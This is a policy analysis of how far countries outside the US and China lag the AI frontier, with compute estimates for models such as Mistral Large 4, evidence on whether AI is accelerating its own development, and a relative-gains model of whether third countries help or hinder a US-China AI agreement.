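A government does not have to make one choice for everything. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) points out that national strategies usually mix commercial, open and home-built models, with more control for the most critical tasks. The following questions therefore apply to one use at a time:

1. Could the service survive a month without its supplier? If so, buy the best closed model. If not, install an open model and test it in advance, so that staff can switch within a day.
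2. Does an open model that the security agency accepts do the job well enough? People who do the work should write the test. If the model passes, adopt it unchanged.
3. If it fails, does a short period of further training fix the problem? Poor Odia or ignorance of Korean tax law may be fixable this way, while weak reasoning usually isn't. If it works, adapt the model, and budget to do so again when a better one appears.
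4. Would the country still need new models if foreign developers stopped publishing them, and can it pay for several generations? Build only if the answer to both is yes.

A country's first home-built model will often score below the best open one, as Sarvam's did, so a low score alone is a poor reason to stop building. The second model is a better guide. If its lag is no shorter than the first one's, the country has paid for two training runs without learning much and should go back to adapting open models.

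## Estimating whether the lag will grow or shrink

In the second half of 2026, the best new models from outside the United States and China were six to eight months behind the frontier. By late 2027 that lag will probably be seven to ten months. The gap in capability may grow faster than the lag, because there is some evidence that frontier progress is speeding up, which would make each month of lag equal to more progress.

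### How a faster frontier changes the lag

The frontier has been gaining 14 ECI points a year, so a developer 12 months behind is 14 points behind. If the frontier moved twice as fast, a 12-month lag would equal 28 points, and the developer would have to double its pace to stay only 12 months behind.

Suppose it can't. A developer is seven months behind and keeps improving by 14 points a year, while the frontier doubles its pace today:

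| Months from now | Points gap | Matching-date lag (months) | Trend lag at the new pace (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 15 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 12 | 22 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 24 | 36 | 15.5 | 15.5 |

The matching-date lag doesn't change for seven months, because the developer is still reaching levels the frontier passed before it sped up. The trend lag halves immediately, because the calculation divides the same gap by a faster rate. Only the points gap reveals the acceleration right away, so a government that tracks just the lag in months could miss it for more than half a year.

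Something similar has already happened to Mistral. The scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026 give this history:

| Model | Release | ECI score | Points gap | Matching-date lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 121.0 | 5 | 11 |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 127.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | 135.3 | 12 | 8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 142.5 | 19 | 16 |

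From Large 2 to Medium 3.5, Mistral gained 15 points while the frontier gained 32, largely through reasoning models. Medium 3.5's lag is longer than the 10 to 12 months that the Intelligence Index implies, though the error interval on its score is consistent with a lag of 12 to 16 months. Large 4 came out too late to be included in these data. Its lag of about eight months on the Intelligence Index suggests that Mistral has since made up much of the lost ground, but one model is a poor basis for a trend.

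### How much computation went into Mistral Large 4

Training computation can be estimated from the hardware:

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. The rest is lost while chips wait for data or for each other. Mistral used about 3,800 chips for roughly two months, or 5.2 million seconds. Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips peak at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and 35% is a reasonable guess for utilisation. The result is

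3,800 × 5.2 million × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

Changing one assumption at a time moves the result by a factor of two at most:

| Change | Operations |
|---|---|
| 4,000 chips, the rounded figure that Franzen gives | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 25% utilisation | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 45% utilisation | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 8-bit arithmetic, at twice the peak speed | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Three more weeks of reinforcement learning on every chip | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |

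A second method, based on the amount of training text, suggests that the central figure is a little high. At six operations per active parameter for each token, 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations would be enough to train on 59 trillion tokens. Alibaba reported using 36 trillion for Qwen3, already a large amount. If Mistral used a similar amount of text, pre-training took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and either utilisation was closer to 20% or Mistral used part of the two months for something else.

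The leading laboratories rarely disclose their training computation now, so the best comparisons are with older models. Apart from the two calculated here, these figures are Epoch AI's estimates:

| Model | Release | Operations | Compared with Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | February 2026 | 7 × 10²³ | 1/24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1/5 |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
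| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 29 |

Mistral probably used less computation for Large 4 than OpenAI used for GPT-4 three and a half years earlier. Even with all the upward changes to the assumptions combined, the estimate for Large 4 would be only about an eighth of the estimate for Grok 4. Comparing Large 4 with DeepSeek-V3 makes Mistral look closer to Chinese developers than it is, because Chinese models have grown a great deal since 2024.

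Yet if Large 4 is eight months behind the frontier, it is more capable than any model released in 2025, including Grok 4. Mistral reached Grok 4's level 15 months after xAI did, with perhaps a thirtieth of the computation. A shortage of chips clearly delays a developer, but by much less than the ratio of computation alone suggests.

### Chips, money, power and staff

The next table applies the same formula to the hardware in other countries, assuming a 60-day run at 35% utilisation. The figures for the two future projects are minimums because they assume the speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while the projects will use its newer Rubin chips.

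| Developer or programme | Chips | Operations in 60 days | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3,800 Grace Blackwell | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | Roughly $6 billion raised |
| Each team in the Korean contest | About 1,000 B200 | 4 × 10²⁴ | About $30 million of chip rental per half-year |
| UAE's Institute of Foundation Models, for K2 Think V2 | Under 2,000 H200 | Under 4 × 10²⁴ | Not public |
| South Korea's frontier programme, from March 2027 | 10,000 Rubin | At least 4.5 × 10²⁵ | $3.5 billion from the state, plus matching private funds |
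| Japan's Noetra, from June 2028 | 27,500 Rubin | At least 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Up to $6.2 billion over five years |

India is hard to place in the table. Its public programme has more than 38,000 chips, but many developers share them, and Sarvam's actual training run was far smaller than anything in the table.

The 30% increase in chips that Lee reported for the Korean teams in late 2026 is too small to change their position. The frontier programme might, since it could give one company ten times as many chips, and faster ones. Noetra's planned machines are larger still, but on the cautious figure above, a two-month training run on them in 2028 would use about a quarter of the compute used to train Grok 4 in 2025.

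Electricity is not yet the tightest limit at this scale. A rack of 72 Grace Blackwell chips draws about 120 kilowatts, or roughly two kilowatts per chip with cooling, so Mistral's run needed less than eight megawatts. If India could buy the chips, the 50-megawatt centre that Sarvam plans with the state of Odisha could power about 25,000 of them.

Mistral does not look especially short of people either. Franzen reports that its science team has grown from three researchers to roughly 300. Comparable numbers for the other developers are scarce, and a headcount is weak evidence of how many people have ever run a large training job. Noetra is borrowing engineers from its member companies, which may mean experienced staff are harder to find in Japan.

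AI hardware is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The computation used to train frontier models is even more concentrated. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the estimated training computation of the models in Epoch AI's database and finds that the United States and China account for "nearly all" of it.

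Poleg gives no percentage for everyone else, and a precise one would mean little because the sum leaves out models without a computation estimate, including many of the strongest American ones. It also splits a model's computation equally among the countries listed for it, so half of any estimate for a Gemini model counts as British. If Google DeepMind is counted as American, the rest of the world's share is even smaller. The data also end in August 2026, before Large 4.

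### What helps followers catch up

If the only thing that helped a follower were cheaper training, its lag would be easy to predict. Suppose the frontier uses *k* times as much computation as the follower, and the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of *e* each year. Then

years behind = ln *k* / ln *e*

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) give a value for *e* that depends only on public knowledge. They took the best-documented public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 a year.

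The United States has about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China. At a growth rate of 1.9 times a year, that gap should put China three years behind, but it is about seven months behind, so something other than computing capacity must be closing most of the distance.

One reason is that national capacity is a crude stand-in for *k*, since American companies use many of their chips to serve customers. Patel and Han also worked at about a millionth of Large 4's computation and left out post-training, where much of the recent progress has come from. They warn that the gains from data may be smaller for large models. They also think better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which does little for a laboratory that cannot afford one.

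Another part is learning from stronger models. A developer can collect a frontier model's answers to difficult problems, discard the wrong ones and train its own model on the rest. This is far cheaper than discovering good solutions by trial and error. It works best for skills where software can check the answers, such as mathematics and coding, and it tends to bring the developer's model close to the stronger one rather than past it. It also depends on access to stronger models. American companies' terms generally forbid customers to train competing models this way, though the companies cannot easily distinguish customers who do so from other heavy users. Open-weight models are a safer source, but the quality of their answers depends on how capable the models are.

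AI coding tools also help small teams. Mistral's engineers can use roughly the same public tools as everyone else, and 300 people with good tools can write the training software that once took a much larger staff. But the tools can't supply the hardware for testing new ideas, so a laboratory with 3,800 chips that generates twice as many promising ideas still has to choose which to try.

All these channels weaken if the leaders become more secretive. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

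### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The strongest reason to expect a growing lag is that the leading laboratories use AI to improve AI, and they have better models and more chips for this work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI-assisted research probably accounts for most of the increase, and METR found no bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration.

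The public ECI scores partly agree. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by 22 points a year to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But the second rate depends heavily on Fable 5. It falls to 16 points a year if the period ends with Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier.

The increase may also have a less dramatic explanation. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, responded to METR's report by pointing out that OpenAI's rate of progress had doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's doubled about a year later. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning, only later. Nobody credited AI assistants for OpenAI's jump, because the assistants of 2024 were too weak. If nostalgebraist is right, each laboratory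 speeds up once, and the frontier as a whole need not speed up again.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models. The ECI trend had no second break by mid-August 2026. No model beat Fable 5 in the nine weeks after its release, which left the frontier two points below trend, well within the normal scatter. The trend on the Intelligence Index looks more like an acceleration, with the frontier's pace rising from about two points a month in the winter of 2025–26 to about four from July to November. But those rates come from different versions of the index, so changes in the tests may explain some of the increase.

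### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, published in November 2026, show a much sharper break. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, this measure depends on how much probability a model gives to each token that actually comes next:

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's results for the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. A lower loss means better prediction. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that models give to the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

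This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are gaining ability seven times faster. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which the loss measure ignores, a limitation that *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also stresses. METR researchers have suggested that the loss broke its trend while the ECI did not because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) notes that this is only a hypothesis.

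The break may also have been a recovery. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and that its model of about March 2026 then combined two years of ordinary research. The data fit this account fairly well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the loss had changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A recovery would widen other countries' gap once, while a self-reinforcing acceleration would keep widening it. There have been too few models since February for the loss data alone to show which happened.

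OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased model with a clearly lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, its best public model. The measured lag leaves out this unreleased model, but OpenAI's researchers may already be working with it while Mistral's researchers use the public one. If laboratories hold their best models back for longer, the measured lag will look stable for a while and then jump when those models are released.

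Google DeepMind has been more cautious. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that the laboratory saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computation and investment. A month later, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). The October account deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it includes figures. It is still discouraging for Mistral and LG, which lack the computation and investment that DeepMind credited.

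Research also requires judgement, which AI still lacks in important ways. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Until AI's judgement improves, the leaders' dependence on human researchers will probably limit how much they can accelerate.

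### What to watch in 2027

The two forecasts differ on whether the frontier keeps its pace of 14 ECI points a year or moves to something like 28. Several results due over the next year should help to tell them apart:

| Observation | Steady frontier | Accelerating frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Best ECI score on 1 January 2027 | 166 to 176 | About 178, if the pace doubled in June 2026 |
| Best ECI score in December 2027 | About 183 | About 197, if the pace doubles from December 2026 |
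| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Its fall slows towards the old rate | It keeps falling by 0.15 a year or more |
| Evaluations designed by AI | METR's staff still find few of them useful | METR's staff start using them |
| Changes to DeepMind's code | People still steer most of them | The share that people steer drops sharply |

The ECI score for December 2027 is the best single test, because the forecasts are 14 points apart by then, several times the usual error in a model's score. January's score is a weaker test. If a doubling began only in the autumn, that score would still fall inside Epoch AI's 90% interval for its trend.

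The lag also depends on the followers' own releases. South Korea's contest should produce its two finalists in February 2027, the first models from Noetra and Sakana are due by spring, and Mistral has been replacing its flagship about every five months. If Mistral's next flagship is again about eight months behind and the frontier has kept its old pace, Large 4 was more than a lucky catch-up. If the lag in months holds but the gap in points has nearly doubled, the frontier has accelerated and Mistral has kept up. That would be an impressive result, though it would look like failure on a chart that showed only points.

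## How the relative-gains argument changes with more than two states

Countries whose best models trail the frontier by six to eight months could make an agreement between the United States and China easier or harder to reach. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, political scientists debated the general question of whether a state will turn down a deal that benefits it because another state would benefit more. The simplest models have only two states. Adding other states changes the result, but their number matters less than what they stand to gain and how much the two rivals fear them.

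### Why a state might refuse a good deal

Kenneth Waltz set out the argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), a founding text of modern realism. Realists start from "anarchy", by which they mean only that no authority stands above states to enforce their promises or protect the weak. A state that feels insecure therefore has to ask who will gain more from a deal, as well as whether it will gain. If its partner gains twice as much, the partner may use the difference to damage or destroy it.

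Other scholars, including Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same starting point by modelling cooperation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. When the players expect to meet again, fear of retaliation can deter cheating, and international institutions can help by exposing it.

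Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that these scholars had misunderstood realism. Cheating is one obstacle to cooperation, but a state may also refuse a deal it expects everyone to keep, because a partner that gains more could become a domineering friend or a stronger enemy. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) notes that a basic cooperation game shows the long-run benefit of cooperating but gives no reason to dismiss this worry.

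Grieco expressed a state's view of a deal as

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

where *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain and *k* is its sensitivity to the gap. If the state gains 1 and its partner 1.2, the state accepts as long as *k* is below five. Grieco thought that *k* was always above zero but varied a lot. It is higher towards an old adversary than an ally, and higher in military matters than in trade.

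This argument doesn't rule out cooperation, since a deal with equal gains keeps its full value in Grieco's formula, but negotiators have to get the division right. Milner (1992), in *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations*, quotes Grieco's later view that whole international arrangements may collapse because they don't share gains and costs in a balanced way.

### Snidal's reply

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that states might seek relative gains and examined what would follow if they did. In his two-state model, a state values a deal at *V* − *rW*, where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its rival's gain and *r* is the fraction of the rival's gain that it subtracts. According to *相対的利得と国際交渉のダイナミクス* (海老名, 2022), *r* covers both the threat that the rival's gain poses and plain envy.

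Snidal's formula looks different from Grieco's, but the two accept and reject the same deals:

*V* − *k*(*W* − *V*) = (1 + *k*)(*V* − *rW*), where *r* = *k* / (1 + *k*)

The factor 1 + *k* changes only the scale. As *r* rises from 0 to 1, a state goes from caring only about its own gain to caring only about the gap. An *r* of 0.9 is the same as a *k* of nine, a very strong concern with the gap.

Concern about relative gains can also give a state a reason to cheat where it had none. Suppose two states each choose whether to build a weapon. If neither does, each gains 4. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both do, neither gains anything. The table shows what each outcome is worth to a state at three levels of this concern.

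| The state | Its rival | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Goes ahead | Holds back | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Goes ahead | Goes ahead | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Holds back | Goes ahead | −1 | −1.5 | −1.8 |

In the first two columns of values, a state that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too. In the last column, it does better by going ahead whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, the switch happens when *r* passes 0.6.

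Snidal found that only a strong concern for relative gains turns other games into prisoner's dilemmas, and that this effect weakens further with more than two states. When two of several states cooperate, both gain on those that stay out, which partly makes up for an uneven split between them. A state that refuses every uneven deal may fall behind others that keep making deals among themselves.

Snidal concluded that relative gains "cannot prop up the realist critique of international cooperation theory". But he conceded that they do impede cooperation between two states, and that they may still affect the pattern of cooperation when a small number of states dominate. Both concessions matter for AI, which has two dominant states and several much weaker ones and so falls somewhere between his easy and hard cases.

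Even between two states, a strong concern for relative gains may delay agreement rather than prevent it. 海老名 simulated two governments that negotiate repeatedly, each choosing how tough a negotiator to send. Without this concern, they got about three-quarters of the way to the best joint outcome in one round. With a concern of 0.9, they needed about ten rounds to get as far, and with a concern of 1, they never moved. Each round also gave the more suspicious governments less reason to continue. Ten rounds might be acceptable in a tariff negotiation, but AI developers could release several generations of models in that time.

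### Whether force is a usable option

Both formulas take a state's concern for relative gains as given. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, instead derived it from the state's situation. The states in his model want only to do as well as possible themselves. They first decide whether to cooperate. Either can then attack the other, and is more likely to win if it gained more than the other in the first stage. Cooperation breaks down when the losses from fighting would be small enough to make attack a real option, but the same states, with the same preferences, can cooperate when those losses would be too large.

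For example, a deal might bring a state a benefit of 1 today but give its rival a one-in-ten chance of later seizing something worth 20 from it. The expected loss is 2, so the state should refuse, even if it doesn't care how well the rival does. If a nuclear deterrent makes any attack suicidal, the chance of seizure drops to almost nothing and the state should accept.

On this view, *r* is shorthand for the harm a state expects from each unit of its rival's gain. In a later review, *Anarchy in international relations theory*, Powell (1994) accepted that Grieco's formula could serve as this shorthand, but rejected Grieco's apparent claim that every model of a state must include a separate term for relative gains. Negotiators could do nothing about *r* if it were a fixed trait of states, but if it depends on what the rival could do with its gains, better defences or limits on the most dangerous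 uses would lower it.

### Grieco's answers in 1993

In a 1993 exchange with Powell and Snidal, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. The objection has some force, because in Snidal's basic two-state game two states that cooperate always gain the same amount, whereas realists worry most about deals in which one side gains more.

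Snidal replied with an additional proof that his main result, that relative gains matter less as the number of states rises, did not depend on the assumptions Grieco objected to. Snidal's argument about the number of states is stronger than Grieco's as long as the added states are comparable in size to the first two. But a world of two very large states and 20 small ones may work much like a world of two.

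Grieco called Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other important reasons for states to care about relative gains. This is a good point, because a state can exploit a lead without military force. It can raise prices, demand political favours or withhold supplies, as Washington did with Fable 5 in June 2026. Powell's reasoning still holds if "force" is defined to include any means by which the stronger side could do harm. But then a deterrent against military attack lowers *r* by less than his model implies.

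Milner also objected that theorists who claim the number of players affects cooperation often do not make clear whether they mean every state that could take part, only those that negotiate or only those that sign. For relative gains, the count should also include states that take no part in the negotiations, since their gains can worry the signatories just as much.

### A formula for several states

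The two-state formula extends to more states by giving each of the others a weight:

*U* = own gain − *r* × Σ(weight of each other state × its gain)

Here *r* is how much the state cares about relative gains, from 0 to 1. Another state's weight is its share of that concern, so the weights sum to 1. A dangerous rival has a high weight, and a harmless country has a weight near zero. Each gain is what a state gets with the deal minus what it would have got without it. The state accepts the deal if *U* is above zero.

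With two states, the only other state has a weight of 1 and the result is the same as Snidal's *V* − *rW*. With more than two, this formula is simpler than Snidal's analysis. It values a single deal that everyone keeps, while Snidal analysed games in which each state chooses whether to cooperate. It also assumes part of what he set out to prove, because the weights must sum to 1 and any weight given to a new state therefore reduces the rival's. The formula's advantage is that the weights can be very unequal, as they surely are in AI.

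### When both sides gain equally

Suppose a deal gives each of two parties 1 and everybody else nothing. If there are *n* states and a state fears all the others equally, each has a weight of 1/(*n* − 1), so

*U* = 1 − *r* / (*n* − 1)

The next table compares this with a world in which the rival's weight stays at 0.9 however many other states there are. Both columns use *r* = 0.9.

| Number of states | All others weighted equally | Rival keeps a weight of 0.9 |
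|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | – |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| 11 | 0.91 | 0.19 |

Adding France, the UAE, South Korea, Japan and India to the United States and China makes seven countries. If all seven were equally dangerous to one another, relative gains would hardly matter, and the deal would be worth 0.85. If the rival keeps 0.9 of the weight, the deal is worth 0.19, much closer to the two-state value of 0.10. Splitting the remaining 0.1 among five countries or 50 doesn't change the deal's value.

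Every value in the table is positive, so the state accepts the deal in all these worlds. But a low value means that a small additional loss could make the state refuse. If verifying the deal reduced the state's payoff by 0.15, the state would refuse in a two-state world and accept by a small margin with the rival at 0.9.

The weapons game changes in the same way. With two states, it was a prisoner's dilemma at *r* = 0.8. If outsiders neither gain nor lose, the game now depends on *r* multiplied by the rival's weight. With three equal states, the product is 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.6, so a state again has good reason to hold back if it trusts its rival to do so. If the rival's weight is 0.9, the product is 0.72 and the dilemma remains.

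### When the rival gains more

Now suppose the state gains 1, its rival gains 1.2 and *r* is again 0.9. With two states,

*U* = 1 − 0.9 × 1.2 = −0.08

and the state turns down a deal that would have benefited it. If the rival's weight is 0.8 and outsiders gain nothing,

*U* = 1 − 0.9 × (0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0) = 0.136

and it accepts. The outsiders do not have to be strong for this. They tip the decision once their combined weight exceeds about 0.07.

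But outsiders make a deal acceptable only if it was nearly acceptable already. With two states and *r* = 0.9, a state accepts a deal that gives its rival up to 11% more than it gets itself. Outsiders with a fifth of the weight raise that limit to 39%. A deal that gives the rival twice as much would still be unacceptable, since *U* would be −0.44.

The two sides also have an easier remedy, which is for the rival to give up a little of its gain. The original deal is worth 0.3 to the rival in a two-state world, so it can do this and still benefit. If it transfers 0.05 to the state, the gains become 1.05 for the state and 1.15 for the rival, and the state's *U* rises to just above zero. Where the only problem is an uneven split, a small concession may help as much as the existence of third countries.

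### When outsiders catch up

In the last case, two leaders agree to slow down, and each gains 1 because the slower pace is safer. Outsiders do not slow down. They gain 3 by catching up. With *r* = 0.8, a rival weight of 0.8 and an outsider weight of 0.2, the results are:

| Situation | Calculation | *U* |
|---|---|---|
| No outsiders | 1 − 0.8 × 1 | 0.20 |
| Outsiders gain nothing | 1 − 0.8 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) | 0.36 |
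| Outsiders gain 1 | 1 − 0.8 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1) | 0.20 |
| Outsiders gain 3 | 1 − 0.8 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3) | −0.12 |

With their weight unchanged, the outsiders make the deal more attractive if they gain nothing, but it fails if they gain more than 2.25.

All three cases follow one rule. Compared with a two-state world, outsiders change the value of a deal by

*r* × outsiders' weight × (rival's gain − outsiders' average gain)

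The outsiders make the deal easier if their average gain, counting each in proportion to its weight, is smaller than the rival's, and harder if it is larger. Their combined weight determines the size of this effect. The number of outsiders doesn't appear in the expression, so a single follower that both leaders fear could matter more than a dozen that neither fears.

The leaders can't solve this problem through concessions to each other, although they could fix an uneven split that way. Both value the deal at −0.12, so any concession would leave the giver even worse off. They have to limit what the outsiders gain, include them in the agreement or find a deal with larger benefits for themselves.

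Earlier models of conflict among three states also show that a third party can do damage. In *Multilateral Arms Races*, each of three states gets 1 if none of them arms. If one arms alone, it gets 4/3 and the other two get 1/3 each. Their loss is larger than in the example above because the three states are equals, so the game fits a rivalry among three great powers better than it fits two leaders and a distant follower. Gallop (2016) found that a third state can make war unavoidable even when all three know one another's strength and aims. Each state in that model can fight for what it wants, so the result applies only to outsiders with real power over the outcome.

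### When the weights are wrong

The formula's weakest assumption is that fear of the rival shrinks when other states matter more. With only two states, as Powell points out in his 1994 review, neither can form an alliance against the other, so each has to rely on its own strength. Third states that are strong enough to be useful allies might make a rival's small advantage less threatening, but they might also join the rival.

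If fear of the rival doesn't shrink, the rival keeps a weight of 1 and outsiders add to the total. In the example with the uneven split, the result stays at −0.08 however strong the outsiders are. In the slowdown example, giving outsiders an extra weight of 0.2 lowers *U* from 0.20 to −0.28. On this assumption, outsiders that gain from a deal can only make it less likely. A realist should press Snidal's argument mainly on this point, because an American official may not fear China any less just because South Korea has a good laboratory.

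The two leaders may also weigh the same outsiders differently. Suppose the outsiders in the slowdown example are American allies and Washington gives them no weight, which leaves China with a weight of 1. The deal is then worth 0.20 to the United States, and it accepts. If Beijing gives those allies a weight of 0.2 and expects them to gain 3, it values the deal at −0.12 and refuses. Beijing would still refuse if the United States promised to slow down, unless the allies' expected gain also fell below 2.25.

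## Applying the argument to agreements between the United States and China

If the United States and China both stopped improving their models, a developer like Mistral could reach the level where they stopped in about seven months. Seven months is long enough to cover the short waiting periods that American companies now discuss, but a complete one-year stop would need other countries to take part.

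Talks between the two governments have barely begun. In September 2026 they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that within a week, President Trump had rejected those calls and announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six American technology companies. Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, would support a pause only if it were global, verifiable and included China.

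### How much weight the followers deserve

By lag alone, third-tier developers deserve almost as much attention as Chinese ones. Their best models of 2026 were six to eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months for China, though it used a different scale.

But a short lag only shows that a country will soon have models like today's best. The leaders also worry about who could build better ones, which takes far more computing capacity than any third-tier developer has.

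The weights are a matter of judgement because no data measure them directly. Washington has little reason to give the whole third tier more than a tenth of the weight, because most of these countries are its partners and buy its chips. For the same reason, Beijing might give them twice as much. In the slowdown example, where outsiders gain three times as much as each leader, the deal fails once a leader gives them more than an eighth of the weight. Washington would probably give them less than that, while Beijing could give them more.

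### The case that the followers are too weak

Third-tier countries spend far too little to overtake the leaders. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) expects five American companies to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. The EU's tender for up to seven large AI data centres aims to attract €30 billion in public and private money, spread over several years. CEPA's *Who is winning the AI race* rates European models as mid-tier at best and says Europe still depends on American cloud companies for computing.

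This is good evidence that no third-tier country will soon overtake the frontier while it is still advancing. It is weaker evidence that none would overtake it if it stopped, because matching a known level of capability costs much less than reaching it first, as Mistral showed when it caught up with xAI's Grok 4.

The UAE could become an exception, because its weakness depends largely on the chips the US government lets it buy. In November 2025 the US government approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for G42, the Abu Dhabi company that helped launch K2 Think. That is nine times as many as Mistral used for Large 4. With the same assumptions about speed and utilisation, 35,000 chips could perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 60 days, about a third of Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. An earlier agreement allowed G42 100,000 chips a year, enough to nearly match Grok 4's training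 run.

### American control over Gulf chips

Washington has used chip exports to pull the UAE away from China. It restricted sales to the UAE in 2023 because it feared China would get advanced chips through intermediaries. G42 later agreed to divest from the Chinese company Huawei so that Microsoft could invest $1.5 billion, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025).

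A May 2025 agreement then allowed the UAE up to 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. In return, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*, the UAE promised to match its investments in AI data centres at home with equal investments in the United States. The chips came slowly, and Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reported that the first licences covered only data centres run by American companies. Washington later approved chips for G42, and the same number for Saudi Arabia's Humain, but required both to meet strict security and reporting conditions. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* did not specify those conditions.

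In July 2026 Washington gave up much of this control. Under a new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), the UAE government and approved companies no longer need licences for advanced chips. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) names G42 and Core42 as the approved Emirati companies. Both must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or reapply to keep their status.

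Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that Washington got very little in return. The UAE apparently made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its ties with China. The article suggests that the administration wanted to revive stalled investments and reward a supporter in the war with Iran. It also warns that Chinese companies could now use Emirati data centres remotely, because the old licences had contained the limits on such use.

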